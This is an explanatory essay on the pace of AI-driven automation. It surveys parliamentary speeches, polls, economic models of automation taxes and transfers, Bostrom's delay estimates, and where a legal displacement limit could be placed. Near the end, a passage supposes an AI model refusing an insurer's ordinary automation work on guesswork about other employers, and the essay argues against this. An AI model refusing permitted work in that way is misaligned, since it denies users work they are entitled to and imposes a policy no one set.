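Democracies already combine people's views by electing parliaments. Chueri and Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches made in 33 parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, and used a language model to find and classify those about AI and work. They found only 5,317, about one speech in 285.

| Proposed response | Share of responses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | 55.2% | Infrastructure, help for firms to adopt AI |
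| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Safeguards, worker consultation, bans, robot taxes |
| Training | 20.6% | Reskilling, AI lessons |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Unemployment insurance, shorter working hours |

Many of the responses about regulation had nothing to do with the speed of job loss. In an exploratory breakdown, 36.1% of them were about copyright, creative work and the media, and 27.2% were about protecting workers from displacement. Worker protection therefore made up about 6% of all responses, and some of the measures in that group wouldn't slow anything.

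The public seems to want something else. Labow reports that most Americans think AI is moving too fast, and that about eight in ten told AP-NORC the government should prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. For workers, the Swiss assembly mainly requested training and financial support, but parliaments hardly mention financial support.

Chueri and Törnberg warn that this doesn't prove a gap between voters and politicians, because the surveys and the speeches cover different countries and years. People can also want both investment and protection, and politicians' speeches may not match the laws they pass. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) tested 79 economic policies on its respondents and found no consensus among them on what an AI economy needs.

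If there is a gap, elections may help to explain it, because people cast a single vote on the pace of AI and every other issue. Only radical-left parties responded mainly with restriction. Radical-right parties attract many workers whose jobs are threatened by automation, yet these parties described AI as an opportunity about as often as conservative parties did. A machinist who votes for a radical-right party because of immigration therefore gets a representative who wants faster adoption. Governing parties also favoured adoption more than opposition parties did.

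### Different speeds in different places

If the five groups worked in separate industries or lived in separate regions, each could in principle have its own speed of change, and nobody would need to calculate a median. People also want different speeds for different work. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), American workers welcomed automation of some of their tasks, often because it would free time for more valuable work, but resisted it in creative work. A publisher could, for example, automate its invoices this year and keep using human illustrators.

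Letting groups set their own pace works best where customers can't easily go elsewhere. A town can decide how quickly its schools, courts and care homes adopt AI, and a neighbouring town's choice makes little difference. A town whose main employer is an insurer has much less control over that firm's pace. Suppose it votes for a 20-year transition, with 5% of claims jobs disappearing each year. Insurers elsewhere finish in 5 years and cut their prices, so the local firm loses a tenth of its customers annually. It then has to shed staff at twice the speed the town voted for, even before it automates anything. Workers who lose jobs in fast-changing industries will also look for work in slower ones.

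A rule that covers a larger area can contain more of these spillovers, but it also has to reconcile more disagreement. American states have begun to write their own AI laws, and the White House published a framework in March 2026 for a national standard that would override them (Hayden, 2026, *Patchwork or Consensus?*). A national standard could stop firms from moving work to the most permissive state, but a weak one would also stop any state from going slower.

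Nobody can impose a standard on all countries. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) argue that the race to build more capable AI is a stag hunt, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, everyone does best if all cooperate, but each person will cooperate only if they trust the others to. The two translators would be in a stag hunt if rushing ahead alone were worth 2.5 to each of them instead of 4, because each would then prefer to adopt AI gradually if the other did too. Landemore and Tang propose verification and a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, as a witness that all sides could believe.

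That could work for capability pace if governments think a shared slowdown is worth more than a lead. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes President Trump's reply to the September proposals, "whoever wins AI, wins", which suggests that at least one government doesn't think so. For deployment, the translators' original payoffs seem more accurate, so knowing that the others will wait doesn't remove the temptation to go first. Slowing deployment takes a rule with penalties, and the rule has to cover everyone who competes for the same customers.

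## When slower automation raises welfare

A rule that slows deployment is worth having only if the slower path leaves people better off. A small model shows what that depends on. Suppose AI takes over a share X of an economy's work over T years, at a steady speed v = X/T. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit of b a year, and changing at speed v reduces welfare by kv²/2 a year.

On average, half of the change is still missing during the transition. Compared with an instant change, society therefore forgoes benefits of

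bXT/2

The yearly adjustment cost, added up over T years, comes to

T · k(X/T)²/2 = kX²/(2T)

Forgone benefits grow as T gets longer and adjustment costs shrink. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at

T = √(kX/b)

With b = 1, X = 0.3 and k = 30, the best length is 3 years, and each kind of loss is 0.45. Quadrupling k alone raises the best length to 6 years, while quadrupling b alone lowers it to 1.5 years. For 20 years to be the best length, k would have to be about 1,333. A transition twice or half as long as the best one raises the total loss by only 25%.

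The model doesn't discount later years, treats AI as equally useful throughout, and leaves out the workers who would retire during a slower change. It also adds everyone's gains and losses together, so it can't show who ends up worse off.

It also doesn't explain why a government should get involved. If the same people enjoyed the benefits and bore the losses, they would choose 3 years without government intervention. But if employers set the speed and bear only a quarter of the adjustment cost, they act as if k were 7.5 and finish in 1.5 years. Anyone arguing for slowing them down therefore has to explain why employers ignore some of the harm, and economists have proposed several reasons.

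### Workers who cannot borrow

Beraja and Zorzi (2024) find in *Inefficient Automation* that slowing automation can raise welfare when displaced workers have trouble borrowing. When firms automate an occupation, pay in it falls. Workers could earn more elsewhere, but they get only occasional chances to move, may spend time unemployed or retraining, and lose some of the value of their skills. Their income drops and later partly recovers. They would like to borrow against that later income, but few banks lend against future wages, so they cut their spending when their income is lowest. Firms decide when to automate by comparing present costs with future profits at the market interest rate. That rate reflects how people with savings value money now relative to later, while displaced workers who can't borrow need money now much more.

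Suppose an insurer could put off automating its claims work for a year. A claims handler would keep £10,000 of pay this year, but the insurer would lose £12,000 next year. At 5% interest, the loss is bigger than the gain, because £10,000 now is worth only £10,500 next year. But the claims handler is short of money and would give up £13,000 next year to have £10,000 now, so she would gain from the delay even if she repaid the insurer's whole loss. If a bank would lend her the £10,000 at 5%, she would take the loan instead, and the delay would be a waste.

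This is why Beraja and Zorzi call fast automation inefficient as well as unfair. Even a government that didn't care about equality would want to slow it down. In their basic model, the government could make displaced workers better off without hurting anyone, by taxing automation and discouraging some of those workers from moving to other occupations, which would keep up wages there.

To estimate the size of the effect, Beraja and Zorzi fitted a more detailed model to the American economy since 1980, when about 56% of workers had routine jobs. They measured speed by the half-life of automation, the years it takes to get halfway to its final level. Without intervention the half-life is 16 years, and the best policy raises it to 22. This policy is a tax on investment in automation that starts at about 5%, rises to 6.5 or 7% over a decade, and falls to roughly zero by year 25.

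| Group | Effect of the tax, as a permanent change in consumption |
|---|---|
| Workers in automated occupations | +0.80% |
| Other workers | −0.19% |
| Later generations | −0.08% |
| Society as a whole | +0.20% |

In this version the government can only use the tax, so some people lose. The overall gain is small, at 0.20%, or £60 a year for a household that spends £30,000. The abstract of a working version, Beraja and Zorzi (2022), gave a gain of 4%, twenty times as much. Both versions conclude that automation is too fast, but the size of the gain evidently depends heavily on how the model is built. Within the published model it is fairly stable, ranging from 0.19% to 0.29% when Beraja and Zorzi change assumptions about savings, mobility and technology.

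### Taxing the technology for a while

Lehr and Restrepo's *Optimal Gradualism* (2024) recommends a similar tax for a different reason. In its model, a minority of workers lose income for years while everyone else gains, and an extra pound does more good for someone whose income has just fallen. Firms don't waste anything by automating quickly, so the argument for the tax does depend on caring about how income is shared.

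For a single group of displaced workers, the core of their formula for the best tax is

tax rate = (W/M) · (g − 1) · e

W is the total pay of workers still in the disrupted jobs, and M is what firms spend on the new technology. The value of an extra pound to these workers, relative to the average person, is g. The last term, e, is the percentage by which their pay rises when firms use 1% less of the technology. (The full formula adds up such terms for every group in the economy.)

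If W is £100 million, M is £50 million, g is 1.2 and e is 0.2, the best tax is 2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 8%. With an 8% tax, firms use the technology only where it is worth at least 8% more than it costs, so if they cut their use by 1%, or £500,000, society loses £40,000. The cut also raises pay in the disrupted jobs by £200,000 at other people's expense. Each of those pounds is worth 20% more to the workers who receive it, so the shift is worth £40,000. The gain equals the loss, so the tax should go no higher.

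The tax falls as the transition proceeds and reaches zero once all the workers have moved. If half of them have left ten years later, W might be £50 million. If spending on the technology has also grown to £200 million, the best tax is only 1%.

Lehr and Restrepo applied the full formula to the automation of routine jobs in the United States from 1986, to Chinese imports from 1991, and to Colombia's removal of trade barriers in 1990. The ranges in the table reflect different assumptions about how well households can borrow and share risks.

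| | Routine jobs | Chinese imports | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupted workers who move to other work each year | 2.7% | 1.8% | 3% |
| Best tax or extra tariff at the start | 7–16% | 6–15% | 6–14% |
| Disrupted workers' welfare loss without it | 1–3% | 10–12% | 10–12% |
| Their gain from it, in percentage points | 2–4 | 1–3 | 1–2 |
| Loss to everyone else, in percentage points | 1–2 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.1–0.2 |

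The tax takes little from each of the other people, but they far outnumber those it helps. Chinese imports disrupted only 1.6% of American workers. If each of these workers gains 1 to 3 percentage points and everyone else loses 0.01 to 0.05, the total gains and losses are about the same size. Someone who gave every percentage point equal weight, whoever it went to, would have little reason to support the tax.

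Colombia cut its effective tariffs, which include surcharges and other barriers, from as much as 75% to about 25% in two years. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that it should have made a large cut immediately and removed the rest gradually, with a quarter of the extra protection still in place after ten years. The faster reform would have been right only if workers had been leaving the protected industries at 20% a year. Colombia's government had planned a gradual reform but gave it up because it feared that firms wouldn't believe in it and that opponents would stop it halfway. Governments that want to slow down AI adoption have a similar problem, because employers who expect the next government to repeal a tax may wait for the election.

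A tax can also discourage people from changing jobs, since it raises pay in the jobs they need to leave. When Lehr and Restrepo allow for this, the best tax falls faster, and in some cases becomes a subsidy for the technology after a few decades, so that workers still have a good reason to leave. If households can save, the best policy for routine jobs is to block automation entirely for about five years and then allow it gradually. The delay effectively gives workers notice, which is what the claims handler who was training as a nurse wanted.

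### Slower adoption or slower invention?

Lehr and Restrepo treat the speed of invention separately and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Suppose an AI tool costs £100 to make and the government adds a £10 tax. Now suppose there is no tax, but progress is slower and the tool still costs £110 to make. Employers pay £110 either way, so they automate the same jobs and wages are the same. But the tax gives the government £10 to spend on something useful, whereas with slower progress that £10 is spent on making the tool.

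Lehr and Restrepo calculate that if technology had advanced at half the speed, welfare would have been 0.42% lower in the case of routine jobs and 0.05% lower in the case of Chinese imports, even if the government had imposed no taxes. With the best taxes in place, faster progress always raises welfare, which they summarize as "tax it don't trash it" in slides for a talk on their paper.

On this reasoning, people who want to protect workers should slow the deployment of AI, not the development of its capabilities. That doesn't refute the September 2026 proposals to slow AI development, which were mainly about safety, because the model includes lower wages but not harms such as cyberattacks on hospitals. The conclusion also depends on the government being able to tax automation. If a legislature refuses to do so, slower invention can raise welfare in theory, though not on Lehr and Restrepo's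 estimates for these two cases.

### Lost customers

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that displaced workers are also customers, and that when a firm lays people off, other firms lose most of the resulting sales. To illustrate their model, suppose seven firms compete in an industry. A task costs £100 if a worker does it and £30 if AI does, so automating it saves £70. Workers spend half of their pay on the industry's products. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay from new jobs or benefits, so each automated task reduces workers' income by £70 and the industry's sales by £35. The firm that automates the task loses only a seventh of those sales, or £5.

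Automation also gets harder as a firm does more of it. Suppose the cost of fitting AI to a task starts at nothing and rises by £1 with each percentage point of the firm's tasks. Each firm then automates 65% of its tasks, the point at which the next one would cost £65 to fit. All seven would make more profit by stopping at 35%. No firm will stop there alone, because it would miss out on the savings and still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs. The two translators who rushed to adopt AI were in the same position. A tax of £30 per automated task, equal to the sales that automating the task takes from the other firms, would make them all stop at 35%.

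Only a charge on each automated task changes how much automation is most profitable for a firm. A tax on profits doesn't, because it takes the same fraction of whatever the firm earns.

The model covers a single period, so it describes how much firms automate, not how fast. Speed can still affect the 30% figure. If layoffs outpace hiring, displaced workers recover less of their pay and firms lose more sales. If workers recovered all their pay, the problem would disappear.

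There are good reasons to doubt that the effect is large. Firms in the basic model make and sell the same quantity of goods after automating, but at lower prices. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas measure welfare by wages and profits in money, which leaves out what people gain from paying less. The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products, and the problem shrinks when they do. The model has no central bank, which in reality could cut interest rates to support spending. The clearest evidence for the theory would be falling profits during mass layoffs, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that displacement hasn't reached the necessary scale.

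### Lost training

Automation may also reduce what young people learn. Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, studies skills that people can learn only by working beside an expert. Suppose the insurer's best fraud investigator used to train ten juniors on each large case. With AI doing the routine work, she needs four. The other six find jobs under weaker investigators, learn less, and later have less to teach their own juniors. Output rises at once, but growth can then be slower for a long time, even if the number of junior jobs stays the same.

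The juniors would pay for a place with the best investigator, since it would raise their earnings for decades. But they have no savings, they can't borrow against future skills, and their wages can't fall below zero. The investigator therefore has no reason to consider their loss when she decides how much to automate. Automation can also increase training. If AI lets her run three cases at once with four juniors on each, she trains twelve people instead of ten.

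Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic case better, because young workers in exposed occupations have done relatively badly. Nobody has yet tracked whether they ended up with worse mentors. Slower automation would postpone the loss, but would prevent it only if firms used the time to find other ways to train people.

### Unknown risks

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman consider a technology that may turn out to be dangerous after many industries have come to depend on it and some can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that it is safe. It is therefore best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later.

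Suppose that using an AI system in every hospital would bring benefits worth 10 in the first year, but there is a 10% chance that the system has a hidden flaw that would appear within the year and do 200 of damage. The expected loss is 10. A trial in one hospital out of twenty has an expected loss of only 0.5, and if no flaw appears, the other hospitals can start using the system a year later. If the chance of a flaw were 2%, it would be better not to wait, because immediate use everywhere would have an expected gain of 6, compared with 0.3 for the trial.

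A technology's greater power can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. If the benefits and possible damage in this example both doubled, immediate use would have an expected loss of 20. Acemoglu and Lensman reach the same conclusion when the damage is large and grows in line with the technology's productivity. The argument for going slowly fails if nobody studies the trial, or if the flaw appears only when every hospital uses the system.

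### Would transfers do the job better?

Many economists would rather let firms automate at full speed and compensate the losers out of the gains. The people who built these models mostly agree that this would be better if it were possible. Lehr and Restrepo find no reason to tax the technology if the government can send money to exactly the workers who are disrupted. Beraja and Zorzi accept that large enough transfers could remove the borrowing problem completely. Their arguments for slowing down depend on limits to how much governments can pay and whom they can target.

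| Model | Why automation is too fast | What it assumes about transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Beraja and Zorzi | Displaced workers can't borrow | Unemployment benefits exist, but the government can't pay enough to end the shortage of cash |
| Lehr and Restrepo | Displaced workers lose income that they need more than others do | The government can help people with low incomes, but can't single out those the technology displaced |
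| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | Firms take sales from one another by cutting jobs | Replacing displaced workers' pay reduces the problem, but a basic income paid to everyone doesn't |
| Ide | Novices can't pay for the best training | Novices have no savings and nobody lends to them |

Acemoglu and Lensman's argument is different, since money paid afterwards can't undo a disaster. It would survive even if transfers worked perfectly.

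American experience suggests that government compensation for displaced workers is limited in practice. Lehr and Restrepo cite estimates that for every dollar of pay workers lost to import competition, the federal programme for such workers paid out less than one extra cent, and all government transfers together paid about ten. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that to match what their automation tax does for displaced workers, the government would have to give them about $19,000 each, or $1.1 trillion in total. Projected future funding for the existing programme is worth $27.6 billion.

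The trillion-dollar figure makes transfers look worse than they are. A transfer moves money from one person to another without using anything up, but when firms delay automation, nobody gets the output it would have produced. The cost of a transfer to society is the harm done by the taxes that fund it, which is usually much less than the amount transferred.

A tax on automation also needs information that governments may not have. Self-checkout machines and driverless lorries are fairly easy to recognise. Beraja and Zorzi mention a Nevada tax on companies that use autonomous vehicles, a proposal in Geneva to tax automated cashiers, and South Korea's decision to reduce its tax credit for automation. Software is harder to classify, because the same AI subscription may replace one employee and help another. If officials can't identify the workers AI has displaced, they may also be unable to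 identify the software responsible.

The best choice probably depends on how easily the losers can be identified. The insurer knows who its 400 claims staff are, so severance pay can reach all of them, and loans repaid from later wages would address the borrowing problem directly. Neither would reach freelance translators whose rates fall by a third without anyone dismissing them, so slower adoption may be the only help they get.

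### From robots and imports to AI

The estimates come from robots, office computers and Chinese factories, and AI differs from these in ways that affect the best speed.

AI's benefits may be much larger than those in Beraja and Zorzi's model, which is a reason to go faster. In the model, automation raises consumption by only 5.3% over 40 years, so a few years' delay matters little. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, AI makes GDP 32.4% higher by 2030. The people affected may also need less protection. Beraja and Zorzi note that AI that works with language tends to affect skilled, higher-income workers, who can borrow more easily than factory workers or cashiers.

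But AI could also displace people much faster. The pay gap in Beraja and Zorzi's model takes 15 years to open halfway, as it did in the American data, and they found larger gains from slowing down when it opened more quickly. In both their model and Lehr and Restrepo's, a displaced worker finds a new job just as easily when a million others are looking. In reality, men laid off in bad job markets lost far more pay than those laid off in good ones. Lehr and Restrepo call limits on how many people can retrain at once an important argument for gradual change, but they left those limits out of their estimates. A job in either model also matters only for the consumption it pays for, so the lasting unhappiness that unemployment causes isn't counted.

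The choice between transfers and a tax on automation also depends on how many workers are displaced. Lehr and Restrepo found that general benefits were a poor way to help displaced workers, because they mostly affected people whose jobs the technology hadn't touched. If AI displaced a third of the workforce, the same benefits would reach many more displaced workers, and transfers would compare better with a tax.

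In the small model, quadrupling both the benefit and the adjustment cost would leave the best length unchanged. Nobody has measured either number for AI, so a government can't simply copy a 7% tax or a 22-year half-life from these papers. It can still use the advice to start any tax early, announce when it will end, and lower it as people find other work. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that a country acting alone would also have to worry about firms automating abroad.

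That advice assumes displaced workers can find other work. In both transition models, they move to occupations that the technology doesn't reach, where pay is rising. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) examines what happens if AI eventually performs every task that people can, in either 5 or 20 years. Output grows about ten times as fast as usual, but wages collapse as automation nears completion. Slowing automation could bring workers significant gains, but the economy would forgo a growing share of its potential output. A temporary tax would have no natural end date, because displaced workers would have no other occupations to move to. They would need a permanent income from something other than wages, and slower automation could give a government more time to arrange one.

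## What delay costs, and what to do when preference and welfare conflict

People can have good reasons for wanting slower change even when the delay would do great harm. Amodei, who wants AI companies to slow down, also writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a rule that protects claims handlers also slows down medicine, other families will lose people to diseases that would otherwise have been curable in time.

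### The case for speed

Golden Rice shows how much harm a delay can do. Scientists added vitamin A to rice because many poor children get too little of it. The rice had existed since about 2000, but by 2014 no country had introduced it. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice no progress to be seen do we still need it*, argue that misguided regulation led to the loss of millions of healthy life years and billions of dollars. Any such estimate depends on how many people would have grown and eaten the rice. Most of the people who opposed it probably got enough vitamin A themselves.

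Delay can also hold back the incomes of poor people, and the loss may compound. Suppose a country has an average income of $2,000 and grows 4% a year, and AI would raise its growth to 6%. If the country waits ten years for AI, its average income will then be about $2,960 instead of $3,580. Even if it grows at 6% from then on, the gap will widen from $620 to about $2,000 a year over the next twenty years. If AI instead gives only a one-off boost, the country catches up once it adopts AI and loses only the extra income from the years it waited. Nobody knows yet whether lasting faster growth or a one-off boost is more realistic.

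Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, estimates the cost of delay in years of life. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, would lead to medicine that keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. Suppose the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, and a failed launch kills everyone. Launching gives people more years on average if

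(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. If the new medicine added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

People could also launch later, after more research has made the technology safer. Bostrom's formula for the best wait is

t = (1/r) · ln[ p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

p is the risk of catastrophe today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If people have 40 years of life left before the launch and 1,400 after it, m₀ is 2.5% and m₁ is 0.07%. The formula gives these waits.

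| Risk today | Risk falls by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

Waiting is pointless when research achieves almost nothing, and a long wait is unnecessary when research works quickly.

These waits are too short because the assumed death rate is too high. A rate of 2.5% a year would mean about 205 million deaths, but 170,000 deaths a day comes to only 62 million a year, or about 0.76% of the world's population. The model spreads the risk of death evenly over everyone's life, whereas most people who die are old. With the actual death rate, the 8-month wait becomes about 11 years, or somewhat less because the people now alive get older while they wait. The main tables also assume that no other route to very long lives becomes available first. Bostrom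 accepts that a breakthrough against ageing would justify a longer wait.

Old, sick and poor people have the most to lose from delay, so giving extra weight to the worst off is a reason to go faster. Bostrom notes that surveys may not reveal this. An old woman might gain from speed but ask for caution because she is thinking of her grandchildren.

### Losses that nobody can reverse

In *Astronomical Waste*, published 23 years earlier, Bostrom (2003) had instead concluded that safety matters far more than speed. He calculated that each second of delay in settling nearby galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of a billion years is 10 million years, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. The two papers disagree because the earlier one counts everyone who could ever live,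 while the later one counts only people alive today.

There is a case for caution even without counting the potential value of distant galaxies. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that if AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year, and future benefits are discounted at 3% a year, a planner should accept a risk of immediate extinction only if it is below 0.28%. The calculation assumes that each doubling of income adds less to welfare than the one before, so even enormous wealth can't make up for much risk of losing everything. The limit rises to 97% when the gain is 1,360 extra years of life instead of money, so a figure for acceptable risk means little without a statement of the gain.

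Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, estimates what customers would lose if a leading AI company put safety research first. In one scenario, the risk of catastrophe is 75% at full speed. Doing safety research first and development afterwards lowers it to 8%, even if the research is only about 70% as productive as expected. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including everything they would have received in the first two years. The scenario uses the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, because nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk. Gan also points out that slowing down helps only if researchers use the extra time to make systems safer, because a company that makes the same advances over more months spends longer operating dangerous systems.

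These arguments are about the most powerful systems. When an insurer automates its claims work, extinction isn't at stake, and making the insurer wait needn't delay any cure. So if the rule is narrow enough, people who want slower change at work can have much of it without delaying cures.

### When compensation could settle the matter

The pace people want can relate to their welfare in three ways:

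1. The slower pace also raises welfare, as it does in models where displaced workers can't borrow. Nobody has to choose between the two.
2. The slower pace lowers total welfare, but those who gain from speed could pay the others enough to accept it.
3. People know the costs, have an offer of compensation, and still want slower change.

Suppose the insurer would earn £12 million more by closing its claims department in one year instead of three. Each of the 400 employees would accept the earlier date for £20,000, or £8 million in all. If the insurer pays them £10 million, both sides are better off than under the three-year plan, so blocking the deal would help neither side.

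In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed using such sums to judge policies. On Kaldor's test, a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off. The insurer's change passes, because the insurer could pay £8 million and keep £4 million. On Hicks's test, a change passes if the losers couldn't pay the winners enough to give it up.

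The two tests can disagree when the losers would demand more to accept a change than they could pay to prevent it. Suppose each employee would need £35,000 to accept the early closure but could pay only £5,000 to prevent it. Compensating all the staff would take £14 million, more than the insurer's £12 million gain, so early closure fails Kaldor's test. The staff could raise only £2 million to prevent it, less than the insurer's gain, so it passes Hicks's. The economist Tibor Scitovsky proposed in 1941 that a change should pass both tests.

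Neither test requires anyone to pay. If the insurer keeps the whole £12 million, early closure still passes, but the claims handler has to find money for rent. Defenders reply that if governments always choose policies that pass, most people will gain more than they lose over a lifetime. That is plausible when losses are small and affect different people each time, but much less plausible for someone who loses a career, since displaced workers can lose years of pay and past transfers have replaced little of it. A government that relies on compensation to justify speed should therefore arrange the payment before the layoffs begin.

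### Would people take the money?

No published survey appears to have offered people a specific sum in exchange for faster AI change. The closest evidence suggests that many would be reluctant to accept one. Worried workers in Spain wanted technology slowed but were no keener than others on compensation. *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection* (Rodrik and Di Tella, 2020) describes an experiment in which people read news stories about layoffs with different causes. RIETI's *Perspectives from Around the World 136* reports that the stories only slightly increased support for financial help, while support for restricting imports rose by between 20% and 200%. It rose even when technology had caused the layoffs, although import restrictions do not prevent automation.

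Compensation may be more acceptable for losses from automation than for losses from trade. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) argue that economic nationalists dislike imports for reasons that money can't address, but don't have the same objection to machines in their own country.

Compensation is popular when people don't have to choose between it and slower change. CSAIP found that 61 of its 79 economic policies still had more supporters than opponents after people read short arguments on both sides. Americans strongly supported both retraining and compensating workers affected by AI automation, though policies on jobs and training did better than those on income support. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports 84% support for retraining and 71% for a public fund that would share the wealth from AI. Many of these supporters may want both compensation and slower change.

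A payment also replaces only part of what a job provides. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports that most Americans want the dignity and purpose of a paid job even if they don't need the income, so cash alone probably wouldn't win over most worried workers. An offer that includes another job has a better chance, and an experiment could test both offers.

### When informed people still want slower change

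If the claims staff know all the facts and still refuse every sum the insurer can afford, early closure fails Kaldor's test, and the slower plan is better by that standard. Anyone who says the slower plan lowers the staff's welfare must mean something by "welfare" other than people getting what they want.

In a hypothetical country of 10 million adults, 6 million vote to slow AI down everywhere, including in medicine, after studying the evidence and turning down compensation. As a result, a cure for a disease that kills 20,000 people a year arrives three years late. Each of those people would otherwise have lived another 20 years, so the delay causes 60,000 deaths and the loss of 1.2 million years of life.

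**Welfare as satisfied preferences** is the view that a person's life goes better when they get what they want, as long as they understand what they are choosing. It treats people as judges of their own lives. It also removes most of the conflict between preference and welfare for the majority, who want slower change. In a LessWrong discussion of Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that counting years of life leaves out ordinary preferences, such as wanting to live in a world one understands. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences and described his analysis as one possible part of a fuller view.

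But people also want things that barely affect them. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger on a train and hoping that she recovers from an illness. If she recovers and he never hears of it, his life has hardly gone better. Similarly, a voter who wants slower change in an industry she never deals with may benefit little from getting it.

The patients have preferences too, and theirs are probably much stronger. If each member of the majority would give up £500 for the slower pace, the total is £3 billion, or £50,000 for each patient who dies. Few rich countries value a life that low. Weighing preferences by how much each person has at stake would therefore favour the patients, even though a simple vote would favour the majority.

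**Welfare as happiness or objective goods.** People can be wrong about what is good for them. They misjudge how they will feel, and they sometimes stop wanting what they can't have. On this view, a planner should look at how happy people are, or at whether they have things like health, friendship and knowledge. The best pace could then be faster than the one people ask for, or even slower if long unemployment does lasting harm.

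On these figures, delaying the cure would harm patients more than slower change would benefit the 6 million people. To make up for 1.2 million lost years, slower change would have to make each of the 6 million about 7% better off throughout the three years.

The weakness of this view is that somebody else has to judge how much a person values their own life. Bostrom cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The people who made decisions for them consistently underestimated how much the patients valued that time.

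On the democratic view, a people may be entitled to choose how fast AI changes its society, even if the choice makes it worse off. Germany keeps most shops closed on Sundays, and a German who accepts that this costs money can still think Germans should decide. American voters seem willing to give up some benefits for a slower pace of AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans were optimistic about scientific advances from AI but favoured slowing its development. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that voters backed safety rules even if the United States lost its lead as a result.

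Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. Kulveit replied that the comparison leaves out the patient's wishes. A patient may refuse an operation that would save her, and the democratic view gives a whole people the same right. But a patient who refuses surgery risks only her own life, while a majority that votes for delay also refuses the cure for people who voted to have it.

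Voting again later may not help the patients who lost the last vote, because they may be dead by then. Most voters are healthy in any given year, and Bostrom warns that if the people who decide are never very old or very sick, each new group will have its own reasons to wait.

The majority therefore has a strong claim to slower change when it gives up its own income for it, but a weak claim when other people die because of the delay. AI should change offices and shops more slowly, as the majority wants, but the cure should be exempt. That would give most of the majority what they want, and the patients would lose nothing.

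An exemption won't be possible if the cure needs a more powerful general AI system, because slowing the development of such systems also delays the cure. The majority then needs a better reason to slow down than disliking rapid change. One such reason is a serious risk that the system would kill more people than the cure would save, since the patients would be in danger too.

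## Turning a tolerated pace into rules an AI can follow

Suppose that after surveys and votes, a country with ten million workers decides that AI may displace at most 2% of them a year, or 200,000 people, with medicine exempt. Then 100 employers each install an AI system that displaces 5,000 people, or 0.05% of the workforce. Checked on its own against the national limit, each system's plan uses only a fortieth of what the country allows. Together, the 100 systems displace 500,000 people, or 5% of the workforce.

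Every employer here could honestly claim to be far below the limit. So a rule about pace has to involve someone who can add up all the deployments and has the right to tell employers to wait.

### Four places for the limit

The country could put its limit into the objective of each AI system, the written guidelines that developers train their models to follow, the developers' release schedules, or the law.

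| Where the limit is | What its authors can see | Whom they can bind |
|---|---|---|
| One system's objective | The effects of that system's own plans | The firm that runs it |
| A developer's guidelines | How people use that developer's models | Everyone who uses those models |
| A release schedule | When better models come out, but not what employers do with them | One developer, or several if they agree |
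| Law | Totals for the whole country, some months late | Every employer in the country |

Only a law can cover both the total and everyone who adds to it. A legislature also has the best claim to set the number, because voters can remove its members. A developer that wrote "2%" into its guidelines would be deciding for a country that never elected it, and employers who wanted to move faster could switch to a rival's model.

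No law seems to set a numerical limit on job displacement by AI yet. *The Human Utility Factor* (Kandasamy, 2026) compared 32 sets of rules for AI, including the EU's AI Act and the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and found no such limit in any of them. Kandasamy attributes this to the rules all judging one system at a time, so an employer can comply with every requirement while eliminating thousands of jobs.

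Developers' guidelines for their models' behaviour don't specify how fast jobs or customs may change either. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks Claude to respect existing institutions and ways of life, and to avoid casually breaking or remaking what it inherits. The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec states that people should stay in control of how AI is used, and rules out using the models to manipulate people on a large scale. These passages are about power and how people make decisions.

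That omission is probably sensible. A model helping one insurer has no information about what 99 other employers are doing, so if it refused on the suspicion that they were all automating, it would be setting national policy by guesswork. Guidelines can still instruct a model to obey legal limits on displacement, to warn users whose plans would exceed one, and not to help anyone hide layoffs from the officials who count them.

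### Which number to limit

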